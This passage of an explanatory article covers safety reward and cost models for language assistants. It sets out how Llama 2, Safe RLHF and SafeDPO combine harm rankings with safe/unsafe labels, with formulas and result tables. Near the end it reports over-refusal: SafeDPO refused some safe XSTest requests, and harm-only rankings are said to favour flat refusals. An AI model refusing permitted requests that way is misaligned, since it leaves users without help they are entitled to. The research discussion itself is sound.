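The clinicians were asked to choose the better answer overall, not the less harmful one, so the study tests whether general preference can stand in for safety. A clinician who prefers the clearer of two equally safe answers has followed the instructions, but might well have chosen differently if asked only about harm.

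### What a direct test would need

A study of actual harmlessness comparisons would ask raters which of two responses is less harmful. Other raters, who hadn't seen the comparison, would label each response safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Labelling both responses would show whether an unsafe one was preferred because both were unsafe or because the rater picked the wrong one. Asking more raters helps with mistakes when only one response is unsafe, but when both are, the pair needs a better candidate response or a label that marks the preferred one as unsafe.

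The labels would also have to distinguish good refusals from gibberish, which counts as safe but teaches a model to act confused. The responses should come from the model the developer is about to train, on prompts that resemble its actual use, because a count from Alpaca models is weak evidence about a current assistant. To measure the effect on training, researchers would train the same model on equally large datasets with and without pairs in which both responses are unsafe, and have people judge each model's responses one at a time.

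## How is a safe-or-unsafe label added to a ranking?

A developer who has both comparisons and safety labels for the same responses can train one model on both. The comparisons show how far apart two scores should be, and the labels show which side of zero each score belongs on. Meta's Llama 2 and Safe RLHF both used this approach in 2023. Llama 2's safety reward model gives higher scores to safer responses, while Safe RLHF's cost model gives higher scores to more harmful ones.

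### How Meta collected both judgments

Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model might struggle with both. To collect safety data, they had annotators write prompts they thought would provoke an unsafe response. For each prompt, the annotator saw responses from two versions of the chat model, picked the safer response and stated how strongly they preferred it. Meta chose pairwise comparisons over other formats mainly because they allowed a greater variety of prompts.

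Meta also collected a safety label for its safety data. In 18% of the pairs, the chosen response was safe and the other was unsafe. Both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and unsafe in 35%. Overall, 44% of the responses were unsafe, counting both responses in the 35% of pairs and one response in each of the 18%.

The comparison and the safety labels can't replace each other. In 82% of the pairs, both responses have the same label, so only the annotator's choice ranks one above the other. That choice alone doesn't show whether both responses were safe or both were unsafe, as with the vicious rumour (response A) and the milder insinuation (response B).

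Meta largely decided what counted as safe in these data. Its guidelines listed three broad kinds of risk: criminal activity, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law. Before they could start, annotators had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers in a test that covered sensitive topics and the ranking of responses. In another test, they had to match the judgments of Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions.

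### Preference strength as a margin

Touvron and colleagues modified the ranking loss in two ways, and only one of them used the safety labels. The other used the preference strengths. The ordinary ranking loss treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike, so they subtracted a margin $m$, which is larger for stronger preferences:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at −3 and B at −1, and the annotator called B "better", the second-strongest option. B is then $y_w$, the chosen response, and A is $y_l$. The scores are 2 apart, so the loss without a margin is 0.127. Meta tried a small and a large set of margins. The small set gives "better" a margin of 2/3, which raises the loss to 0.234. The large set gives it a margin of 2, which raises the loss to 0.693, the same as the loss without a margin when the two scores are equal. With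 a margin of 2, the scores would have to be 4 apart to bring the loss back down to 0.127.

The table shows both sets of margins and how often the helpfulness reward model then agreed with annotators about which response was better.

| Preference strength | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy with no margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
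| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better/unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gains were small, and the large margin slightly hurt accuracy on the closest pairs. Margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes. Touvron and colleagues saw this as a reason to work on calibration, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in how rewards are distributed. Meta later dropped the margin, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that its benefit shrank as the data grew. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training on preference strength has not become standard practice, and most developers use only which response won.

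A margin cannot determine which score separates safe responses from unsafe ones, because the loss still depends only on the difference between two scores. This is true even if the developer calculates the margin from ratings of single responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a chosen response rated 5 out of 5 and a rejected one rated 2, for a margin of 3. Ratings of 4 and 1 would give the same margin, because subtracting the ratings discards the information about how good each response is.

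### The pairs Meta left out

Meta's three groups don't include pairs in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one. Touvron and colleagues excluded these pairs because they believed people would also prefer the safer response. They don't report how many pairs this affected.

The exclusion is easy to defend if it only removes mistakes. Meta asked annotators to choose the safer response, so an annotator who chose a response labelled unsafe over one labelled safe must have made a mistake in either the choice or the label. Dropping the pair keeps that mistake out of training.

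But the stated reason is a broader claim about what people prefer, and that claim can be false. Meta's guidelines treat unqualified medical advice as a risk, yet a worried parent may well prefer a specific answer about a child's fever to a safe but vague one. Elhassan and colleagues concluded that preference is a poor proxy for safety even when clinicians are comparing medical answers.

Excluding the contradictory pairs also removes an easy measure of how often annotators' choices and labels disagree. The choices and labels always agree in the remaining mixed group, which makes the annotators look more consistent than they may have been. The test results cover the same three groups, so the exclusion probably raises Meta's accuracy on mixed pairs.

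In the annotation guide for BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues tell annotators to rank every unsafe response below every safe one and call any other order a "logical error". This prevents contradictions between rankings and labels during annotation instead of removing them afterwards. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) uses labels to decide which comparison to follow. In one of its baselines, the more helpful response wins if both are harmless, and otherwise the more harmless one wins. None of these rules helps with A and B, because both are unsafe and B can win without contradicting any label.

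### What the labels changed in Llama 2

To use the safety labels, Touvron and colleagues added an auxiliary safety loss to the safety reward model. They don't give its formula, saying only that it teaches the model to discriminate between safe and unsafe responses. It is probably a classification loss on the same score, since they counted a response as classified unsafe if its reward was below zero (which they express as a score below 0.5 after applying $\sigma$). They also don't say how heavily they weighted the safety loss relative to the ranking loss, so nobody outside Meta can reproduce the experiment exactly.

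They did publish a comparison of the reward model with and without it:

| Result on Meta's safety test set | Ranking loss only | With safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy, chosen safe and other unsafe | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| Ranking accuracy, both safe | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Ranking accuracy, both unsafe | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Ranking accuracy, all pairs | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Recall of unsafe responses | 73.0% | 90.4% |

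Recall, the share of unsafe responses that the model classifies as unsafe, rose by 17.4 percentage points. Ranking accuracy on pairs in which both responses were unsafe rose by only 0.4 points, so the labels moved the zero point but hardly changed the order.

Suppose a model trained only on comparisons gives two unsafe responses, A and B, rewards of −1.6 and +0.4. It ranks the pair correctly but classifies only A as unsafe, because only A's reward is negative. If the safety loss lowers both rewards by 1.4, to −3 and −1, the model classifies both as unsafe. Recall on this pair rises from 50% to 100%, and ranking accuracy stays the same.

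The 0.4-point gain may not be real. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 batches of annotations for testing. Even if all 14,000 concerned safety, about 4,900 would be pairs of unsafe responses at the 35% rate, and 0.4 points would be about 20 pairs. Touvron and colleagues don't report a margin of error. With or without the labels, the model is not much better than chance at deciding which of two unsafe responses is worse.

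The labels could not have helped much more with this, since A and B have the same label. The small improvement could have come indirectly, if learning to recognise unsafe text also made the model better at judging harm.

The rise in recall also needs some caution, because a model can achieve perfect recall by labelling every response unsafe. If the test set has the same mix as the full data, such a model's *precision*, the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct, would be only 44%. Touvron and colleagues don't report precision for a cut-off of 0.5, but they do for the stricter cut-off of 0.15 that they used when training the assistant. At that cut-off, precision was 89%, but the model identified only 55% of the unsafe responses.

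At least one of their published examples looks like a false alarm at the 0.5 threshold. A user asks the assistant to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. One version of the assistant happily accepts and complains about thin crusts and pineapple. The safety reward model scores this response at 0.44, which counts as unsafe. A single example can't show how common such errors are, but it does show why recall isn't enough, since recall doesn't count false alarms.

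Another reason ranking accuracy barely moved is that it compares only responses to the same prompt, whereas a single cut-off applies to all prompts. If the model scores every response about chemistry too high and every response about dating too low, it may still rank each pair correctly. Safety labels can correct both errors without changing ranking accuracy. The improvement in recall could therefore come from one shift in scores across all prompts, from separate shifts for different prompts, or from both. Comparing precision at the same cut-off before and after adding the safety loss would help show how much the model had learned beyond labelling more responses unsafe across the board.

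Even without labels, Meta's reward model identified 73% of unsafe responses, so its zero point can't have been entirely arbitrary. The ranking loss may partly explain this. Each comparison pushes one score up and the other down by the same amount, so scores that start near zero tend to stay spread around it, with many of the more harmful responses below it. In a separate test, three annotators rated responses on a seven-point scale, and the average rewards were well calibrated with their ratings. Touvron and colleagues took this as support for using the reward to judge single responses, even though they had trained the models on pairs. For the safety model, the labels probably contributed to this result too.

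### The loss in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues give the full formula for their cost model. Annotators labelled and ranked the responses as in BeaverTails. Each prompt had three to six responses, which made three to 15 pairs.

The researchers turned each label into a sign $s$, which is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. If $c(y)$ is the cost model's score for a response $y$, the loss for one pair is

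$$-\log \sigma\big(c(y_m) - c(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_m\, c(y_m)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, c(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_m$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The first term is the ranking loss, with the order reversed because a cost should rise with harm. The other two terms are the classification loss, one for each response. Multiplying a response's cost by the sign of its safety label gives a positive number if the cost is on the correct side of zero and a negative number otherwise. The classification loss is therefore small when unsafe responses have clearly positive costs and safe ones have clearly negative costs.

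Although the classification terms look different from a comparison, Dai and colleagues show that they are comparisons too. They imagine a response $y_0$ to the same prompt that lies exactly on the safety line, so its cost is zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater would judge $y$ more harmful than this imagined response is

$$\sigma\big(c(y) - c(y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(c(y) - 0\big) = \sigma\big(c(y)\big)$$

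An annotator who labels $y$ unsafe is in effect judging it more harmful than the imagined response $y_0$, which has probability $\sigma(c(y))$. An annotator who labels it safe is judging $y_0$ more harmful, which has probability $\sigma(-c(y))$. Both probabilities can be written as $\sigma(s\,c(y))$, the expression inside the classification terms. Nobody has to write $y_0$ or know what it contains.

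This also prevents comparison scores from shifting by a different amount for each prompt, because each prompt has its own imagined response with a cost of zero. Unlike a standard refusal fixed at zero, the imagined response is at the edge of what annotators accept, so a useful answer with a small risk can still have a negative cost.

The equivalence assumes that the same function $\sigma$ describes both how reliably raters tell two responses apart and how reliably they place one response relative to the line between safe and unsafe. The model therefore predicts that 12% of raters will wrongly rank two responses whose costs differ by 2, and that 12% will mislabel a response whose cost is 2 away from zero. People might be more consistent at one task than the other, but the formula has no separate setting for that.

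### A worked example

The harm scores used so far are +3 for A and +1 for B. A and B are both unsafe, so both signs are +1. The first column of the table gives the loss for these scores, and the second gives the loss after subtracting 5 from each score.

| Part of the loss | A at +3, B at +1 | A at −2, B at −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: A is more harmful than B | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Label: A is unsafe | 0.049 | 2.127 |
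| Label: B is unsafe | 0.313 | 4.018 |
| Total | 0.489 | 6.272 |

The ranking loss is the same in both columns because A's cost is 2 above B's in each. When the labels are included, the total loss for the second set of scores is almost 13 times that for the first. Under the original scores, the predicted share of raters who would call the response unsafe is 95% for A and 73% for B. After the subtraction, those shares fall to 12% and 2%.

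The ranking loss pushes A's cost up and B's down by the same amount, so their average stays the same. The label terms push both costs up, and push harder the further a cost is on the wrong side. When A's cost is −2 and B's is −4, the label terms' upward push on B is about eight times as strong as the ranking loss's downward push. Training would therefore raise both costs, while the ranking loss would still push A's cost higher relative to B's.

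With only these two labels, training would keep pushing the costs up, because raising every cost increases the predicted probability that A and B are unsafe. Response C, which declines to write a rumour and suggests raising the grievance openly, has a cost of −2 and is labelled safe, so its label pushes the costs down. Adding 5 to every cost would move C to +3 and raise its label term from 0.127 to 3.049.

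Even labels for all three responses only place the zero point somewhere between B and C. If the distances between the scores stay fixed, the three label terms have the lowest total when every score is about 0.6 higher than in the example, which puts A at +3.6, B at +1.6 and C at −1.4. To locate the zero point more precisely, a developer needs labels for responses close to it, and annotators are most likely to disagree about those.

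The formula also shows the effect of the kind of pair that Meta excluded. Suppose an annotator labels B unsafe and C safe but mistakenly ranks C as more harmful. The labels push B's cost up and C's down, while the ranking loss pushes them the other way. For this pair alone, the total loss is lowest when both costs are zero. A contradictory pair therefore pulls both responses towards the line between safe and unsafe, where the model's safety predictions are least certain. Dai and colleagues based their annotation guides on those for BeaverTails, which forbid such rankings.

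In the second and third of their three training rounds, they also added a small penalty on the square of each cost. The penalty keeps the scores from growing too large, but it also affects the zero point. With only the ranking loss and no labels, it would centre A and B around zero and put B on the safe side, like the conventions that make scores average zero. At its weight of 0.01, the penalty would add only 0.05 to the loss in the first column of the table, so the labels should easily outweigh it.

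*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the comparisons overwhelm the labels. Six responses have six labels but form 15 pairs, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of responses. In Dai and colleagues' formula, however, every pair adds two label terms and one ranking term to the loss, so with six responses each label is counted five times. The repetition adds no new information, but it keeps the ranking terms from outnumbering the label terms.

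### How accurate is the cost model?

Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each of three rounds and a unified model on balanced data from all the rounds. They tested how often each model correctly ranked two responses by harm and how often it scored a single response on the correct side of zero.

| Test accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
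| Safety classification | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

In every column, the model was more accurate at classifying a response as safe or unsafe than at picking the more harmful of two. This doesn't mean that labels provide better information than rankings, because two similar responses are hard to rank but may both be easy to classify if they are far from the boundary between safe and unsafe. For example, the model can classify two vicious rumours as unsafe with near certainty but do no better than chance at picking the worse one.

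Classification accuracy fell by 11 points after the first round, and Dai and colleagues don't explain why. The data changed between rounds, though. The first round used responses from Alpaca-7B, which readily produced both safe and unsafe answers. Later responses came from models already trained with Safe RLHF, and some of the prompts were new attacks written to expose remaining weaknesses. More of those responses may have been borderline between safe and unsafe. The share of safe responses probably changed too, which makes the percentages hard to compare, because a classifier that labels every response safe scores higher when more of them are safe.

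These figures also don't show how much the labels contributed, because the table has no cost model trained on comparisons alone. The table doesn't separate both-unsafe pairs from the rest, so ranking accuracy on pairs like A and B could be much lower than the overall figure of around 75%. Meta's model reached 64.5% overall, but on different responses, and Meta's pairs became harder to tell apart as its assistant improved. Meta's experiment is better evidence for the effect of adding labels to a ranking, even though its formula is missing.

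Human labels give some independent support for where Safe RLHF's zero point lies. The unified cost model's scores for Alpaca-7B's responses to a set of evaluation prompts fell almost evenly on either side of zero, and human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses on the evaluation set harmful. The two totals could agree even if the model and the annotators disagreed about many individual responses, but a badly misplaced zero would have produced a very different split.

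Later researchers have used a cost of zero, as scored by a cost model, as a practical threshold for safety. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* treats responses with a negative cost as safe when choosing preferred responses for DPO. In practice, it also accepts costs slightly above zero, because a limited set of candidates may contain none with a negative cost.

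## Does the ranking still help once every response has a safety label?

A developer who has labelled every response as safe or unsafe could skip the harm comparisons and train an ordinary classifier on the labels. Two teams tried this and reached opposite conclusions.

Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with a safety classifier and used its *logit*, the raw score before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, as the measure of harm. GPT-4 then compared the resulting assistant's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, the model they had started from. Harmlessness improved much less than it did with the combined cost model. They plot this gap without giving numbers, and their main text doesn't explain how they trained the classifier.

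*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports the reverse. The researchers used safety labels alone, on 2,500 prompts with responses, to train a cost model that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. In one experiment, they trained the assistant with Safe RLHF's method, changing only the cost model, and had people judge the assistant's responses one at a time. The share of safe responses rose from 64.0% to 75.3% on their own prompts, and from 57.0% to 71.0% on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts. When they also changed how training penalises harm, both shares passed 90%.

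Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. An assistant can do better in GPT-4's comparisons by being less harmful than Alpaca even when both responses are safe, but a classifier provides little incentive to improve a response that is already safe. Human safety labels don't measure differences between safe responses. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because people also compared the finished assistant from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts, and judged it less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times. However, that version also included the new penalty.

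### The five-response example

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes the problem to the ranking itself, because comparisons soon outnumber labels. Each comparison of two safe responses pushes up the cost of the more harmful one, so enough comparisons might push that cost past the safety threshold.

The paper supports this with a worked example. One response is very safe, and its cost stays fixed at −0.9. A second response is also safe but slightly more harmful, and the model has to choose its cost, $c$. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the part of the loss that depends on $c$ is

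$$-N \log \sigma(c + 0.9) - K \log \sigma(-c)$$

The comparisons favour a higher $c$ and the labels a lower one. The two balance when

$$\sigma(c)\,\big(1 + e^{\,c + 0.9}\big) = \frac{N}{K}$$

Five responses have five labels and form ten pairs, so $N/K$ is 2. The solved cost is then about +0.12, which puts a response on the unsafe side even though it is always labeled safe.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on fixing the first response's cost at −0.9. The label and the comparisons both push that cost down, and nothing in the example pushes it up. Once it falls below −1.1, the best cost for the second response is negative, even with twice as many comparisons as labels. If the first response's cost is −3, the best cost for the second is −1.07.

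If all the scores are free to move, the ranking and the labels don't conflict. Suppose five safe responses have costs of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5. These costs satisfy every label and every comparison, and scaling them up lowers the loss from both. With each label counted once, the total loss is 2.26 for these costs, 0.25 when they are multiplied by three and 0.0002 when they are multiplied by ten.

The example also counts each label once per response, whereas Dai and colleagues' formula counts it once for every pair the response appears in. With their formula, $N$ equals $K$ and the cost is −0.45, halfway between the first response's cost and zero, no matter how many comparisons there are.

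This holds beyond the example. Suppose a safe response's cost has risen to zero. Each copy of its label pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5, the slope of that term of the loss. Each comparison with a safer response pushes the cost up with a strength equal to $\sigma$ of the safer response's cost, which is less than 0.5 if that cost is negative. Every comparison comes with a copy of the label, so the downward push is stronger. Comparisons with safer responses whose costs are negative therefore can't push a consistently labelled safe response's cost above zero.

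The example understates the researchers' case because it assigns all ten comparisons and all five labels to a single response. In a real set of five, each response appears in four comparisons and, if the developer counts each label once, has one label. Four comparisons would then push up the score of the most harmful of five safe responses, while one label would push it down. A developer who writes the loss that way would have more reason to worry than one who uses Safe RLHF's formula.

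### What could still push a safe response over the line

Real training limits how far scores can spread. Dai and colleagues penalize squared costs, for example, but their penalty is too weak to matter here. Adding it to the example at their weight of 0.01, with two comparisons for every label and both costs free to vary, gives costs of about −4.9 for the first response and −1.9 for the second. The limit would have to be much tighter to reproduce the error.

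Stopping training early could reproduce it too, but again only if labels count once per response. Suppose both costs start at zero and move in small steps, with two comparisons for every label. The second response's cost first rises to nearly 0.2, because the comparisons outweigh its label while the two costs are close. As the gap widens, the comparisons have less effect and the label brings the cost back below zero. If labels are counted as in Safe RLHF, the cost never becomes positive.

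Conflicting judgments are a more serious problem. Suppose 60% of raters call each of two borderline responses safe, but all raters agree that the second is more harmful than the first. Training on the labels alone would give both responses a cost of −0.41. Adding the comparisons, counted as in Safe RLHF, moves the first to −1.24 and the second to +0.30. The cost model now classifies the second response as unsafe, although most raters called it safe.

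This is the researchers' error again, but with a different cause. The formula treats a unanimous order as evidence of a large difference in harm, while the labels suggest that the two responses are equally close to the line between safe and unsafe. Collecting more answers from the same raters wouldn't remove the conflict. Most datasets record only one label for each response, so in practice the disagreement would show up as inconsistent labels on similar responses.

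### Is Safe RLHF's cost model really that wrong?

The most direct evidence in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* comes from training the new cost model on Safe RLHF's own data. The researchers then ran both models on the same 1,000 test examples, with the dataset's labels as the standard:

| Cost model | Safe responses classified correctly | Unsafe responses classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (ranking and labels) | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 |
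| New model (labels only) | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 |

Safe RLHF's model classified 91% of the safe responses as unsafe and 57.8% of all examples correctly. Dai and colleagues reported accuracies between 84.5% and 95.6% for their cost models on their own test data. A model that flags every unsafe response and nearly every safe one may rank responses well but have its cut-off in the wrong place. Trying other cut-offs on separate examples would have tested this.

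*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results that make the 91% hard to accept as a general property of the cost model. The team used the unified cost model from the Safe RLHF project to judge several assistants, and had five people judge two responses to each of 100 questions. For an assistant trained only to imitate example responses, the cost model called 45.5% of responses safe and the people called 43% safe. For one trained by Safe RLHF, the figures were 89.0% and 93.2%. The cost model and the people judged different samples, and similar totals can hide disagreements about single responses. But a model that rejected nine out of ten safe responses could not have called 89% of responses safe.

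*Certifiable Safe RLHF* offers another diagnosis, unrelated to ranking. It argues that the older cost model reacts to alarming words even when the response is harmless. In one example, a user asks how to get into government databases by *social engineering* (tricking people into giving up access), and Safe RLHF's model marks the response as unsafe even though it firmly refuses. The researchers deliberately included safe responses with alarming words in their 2,500 training examples. A developer could add the same examples to a combined model's training data and keep the comparisons.

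The new model also started from a better model. The researchers adapted the top six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained to recognise and refuse harmful requests, while Dai and colleagues used first-generation Llama models. The test on shared data removes differences in training examples but not this difference in starting models.

Outside that test, the two projects also define "unsafe" differently. For its own dataset, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* counts any information that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's stated purpose. When a user asks how citizens in a dystopian novel might smuggle information past surveillance, a response that suggests secret codes and private networks is labeled unsafe. An assistant trained to this standard may well produce more responses that evaluators call safe, especially if the evaluators apply the same standard.

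None of these experiments isolates the effect of the ranking. That would require training the same base model on the same responses and labels, once with the comparisons and once without, then using each version to train an assistant. The classifier experiment by Dai and colleagues has the closest aim, but they don't give enough detail to judge it.

### Using labels to edit the comparisons

In SafeDPO, Kim and colleagues start with pairs of responses ranked by helpfulness. Before training, they use the safety labels to reverse a pair if only the preferred response is unsafe and discard it if both are. They need no comparisons of harm.

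Applied to the request for a rumour, with its invented crimes (A), insinuation (B) and constructive reply (C), the rule works as follows:

| Pair | More helpful | Labels | Pair used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | Both unsafe | None |
| A and C | A | A unsafe, C safe | C preferred to A |
| B and C | B | B unsafe, C safe | C preferred to B |

The rule follows from the strict objective of being as helpful as possible while never giving an unsafe response. Kim and colleagues express this by setting the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. Any safe response then ranks above any unsafe one, and helpfulness decides between two safe ones. Two unsafe responses get the same reward, so their order doesn't affect what the ideal assistant should do.

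Training then uses DPO, with an optional margin that requires a larger gap when a safe response beats an unsafe one. This margin depends only on the safety labels, whereas Llama 2's grew with the strength of the preference. Kim and colleagues prove that adding the margin doesn't change the ideal assistant. Even without it, the assistant gave few unsafe responses.

They trained several assistants on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a collection of about 27,000 training pairs. Safe RLHF's unified models scored the responses, with helpfulness rescaled so that the starting model gets 0 and DPO on helpfulness comparisons gets 10:

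| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.5% | 0.0 |
| DPO, helpfulness comparisons | 37.6% | 10.0 |
| DPO, helpfulness comparisons with a safe winner | 49.8% | 9.1 |
| DPO, harmlessness comparisons | 75.7% | 0.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 4.2 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 4.6 |

The third row shows that a developer gains little by only removing pairs with an unsafe winner. Removing them stops training from rewarding those unsafe responses, but it also discards every case in which a safe response should have beaten a more helpful, unsafe one. SafeDPO reverses those pairs instead, so the model still learns to prefer the safe response.

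SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF is less certain than it looks in the table. In the human evaluation, people judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 93.2% of Safe RLHF's, and rated them almost equally helpful. So in this experiment, a method that used no comparisons of harm did about as well as one that used them. SafeDPO also trained in about 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took nearly ten hours, including training its reward and cost models.

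SafeDPO was also more cautious than Safe RLHF. On XSTest, a benchmark of unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them, GPT-5.1 judged all of SafeDPO's responses to the unsafe requests harmless, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's. But SafeDPO wholly or partly refused 12.4% of the safe requests, while Safe RLHF did so for 3.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to SafeDPO's strict objective, which doesn't allow the assistant even a small risk in borderline cases.

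### What order adds on each side of the line

Ranking safe responses by harm can put the wrong ones first. A flat refusal usually carries less risk than careful medical advice, so raters who compare only harm tend to prefer the refusal. Training with DPO on harmlessness comparisons made the assistant much safer than the starting model but hardly more helpful. If a developer wants the most useful response within a limit on harm, it is better to rank the safe responses by helpfulness, as SafeDPO does.

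Ranking responses by harm still helps near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a small error in a score can change the classification. Within the safe region, a classifier's score is a poor guide to harm because it reflects the model's confidence in the label. The cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* scored a firm refusal to explain social engineering at 0.354 and an explanation of how people make and detect deepfake videos at 0.013. Both scores are on the safe side of the 0.5 threshold, and people labelled both responses safe, but few raters would say the refusal was more harmful.

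Ranking unsafe responses can help an assistant move toward less harmful ones. Suppose an assistant has so far written only A and B, and a classifier is nearly certain that both are unsafe, with logits of 6 and 4. These correspond to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.982, so a penalty based on probability barely falls when the assistant moves from invented crimes (A) to an insinuation (B). The logits are further apart, but training on labels alone doesn't ensure that the worse response gets the higher logit. Comparisons supply that order, which may be why the combined cost model did better in the experiment by Dai and colleagues.

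Ranking two unsafe responses can still help train a cost model that combines rankings with safety labels, such as the one in Safe RLHF. If response B is less harmful than response A, the model can give B a lower cost while still scoring it as unsafe. DPO can't record that B is still unsafe, so discarding pairs in which both responses are unsafe makes more sense in SafeDPO than it would in Safe RLHF.

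Kim and colleagues have some evidence on whether the discarded order helps. They added their label-based margin to a version of DPO trained on harmlessness comparisons, which keeps both-unsafe pairs in the raters' order. At the largest margin reported for this version, the share of safe responses rose from 76.8% to 93.9%, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO. Keeping the order among unsafe responses gave no visible advantage, although the two methods also rank safe responses differently. The most likely benefit is that an assistant's remaining failures might be milder, but the share of safe responses doesn't measure severity.

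The rule would also discard 35% of the pairs in Meta's safety data for Llama 2 and at least 80% of those that Kumar and colleagues examined in PKU-SafeRLHF. If raters saw only A and B, the request for a rumour would disappear from training. Prompts that the model answers only harmfully are the most likely to disappear. Kim and colleagues point out that a safe refusal is always available as a response. A developer could write one, or something closer to C, for every such prompt and pair it with each harmful answer. In the rumour example, training would then lose only the order between the two smears.

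## What changes when harmlessness and helpfulness are judged separately?

SafeDPO starts from comparisons of helpfulness alone, so it needs raters who can judge which response is more useful while ignoring the harm it might do. Asking for one overall preference is simpler and leaves each rater to weigh usefulness against harm.

### Two raters who differ only in their weights

Suppose two raters judge the earlier responses to the request for a rumour, which were invented crimes (A), insinuation (B) and a constructive reply (C). They agree exactly on how helpful and how harmful each response is, and each prefers the response with the highest helpfulness minus $w$ times harm. The lenient rater sets $w$ to 0.2, and the strict rater sets it to 1.

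| Response | Helpfulness | Harm | Lenient rater's total | Strict rater's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | +1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 1.4 | 3 |

The lenient rater ranks A first and C last, and the strict rater ranks them in the reverse order. They disagree on every pair, yet they would agree on which response in each pair is more helpful and which is less harmful.

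If a company hires equal numbers of both kinds of rater, the raters split evenly on every pair, and the ranking loss is lowest when all three responses have the same score. The reward model then scores the response with invented crimes as highly as the constructive one. Hiring more raters won't help unless the mix changes, and then the scores depend on which raters the company hires.

*ProSocialAlign* (2025) describes something similar among real annotators, who chose between three systems' responses to 100 queries. When their votes split evenly, the choice often required weighing one quality against another, such as sensitivity against helpfulness. This is the researchers' interpretation of the tied cases, and they did not measure how much weight any annotator gave each quality.

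An overall preference records how people would balance usefulness and harm in a particular case, which separate rankings do not. With separate rankings, the developer usually has to set that balance before training an assistant, and may do so by limiting harm or by giving usefulness and harm fixed weights. A company that trusts its raters' judgment more than its own formula has a reason to ask for the overall preference.

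### The two-stage procedure

For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues divided the work into two stages. Annotators first label each response against the 14 harm categories, then make the two rankings with these labels visible. If they think a label is wrong, they can flag it and rank the response by the label they consider correct. The research team then rechecks the comparisons that involve that response.

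Dai and colleagues followed the same procedure for Safe RLHF, which they illustrate with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and explains the legal risks, while the other answers the question more completely and is better structured. The refusal is judged more harmless and the other response more helpful. A single overall preference would have identified the winner without the reason it won.

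Raters who judge harmlessness separately from helpfulness are still only ranking responses against each other, so the safety label is needed to show that the refusal is acceptable.

In one published example from PKU-SafeRLHF, a user wants to steal classified information from a government database, and both responses recommend phishing emails. The annotations mark both responses as unsafe, with the highest severity grade, but also record one as more helpful and the other as less harmful. Only the labels and grades show that the less harmful response is still unsafe.

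### Do raters agree more often?

Dai and colleagues tested how separate judgments affect agreement, using responses from their first round of training. For comparison, they had crowdworkers give one overall preference instead of two rankings and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Two raters choosing at random would agree on half the pairs, so the last column rescales agreement from 0% (chance) to 100% (perfect agreement).

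| Judgment | Agreement between raters | Position between chance and perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.00% | 38% |
| Safety (harmlessness) | 66.53% | 33% |
| One overall preference | 61.65% | 23% |

This is what we would expect if raters disagree partly about how to weigh harmlessness against helpfulness. But the safety labels may explain part of the result for harmlessness. Annotators see the same labels and have to rank safe responses above unsafe ones, so they should agree on nearly every pair that contains one of each. If such pairs made up 18% of the data, as they did in Meta's safety data for Llama 2, and raters always agreed on them, agreement on the remaining pairs would be only about 59%. The helpfulness ranking has no such rule, so its higher agreement is better evidence for separating the questions.

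Ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately doesn't guarantee high agreement. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as for overall preference in Safe RLHF. The two projects used different responses, so differences in agreement between them may have little to do with the questions crowdworkers were asked.

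Two raters also have more to agree on when they make two rankings. If agreement on helpfulness is independent of agreement on harm, the Safe RLHF raters would match on both rankings for about 46% of pairs. Separate rankings give a developer two somewhat more reliable answers, but fewer pairs on which two raters agree completely.

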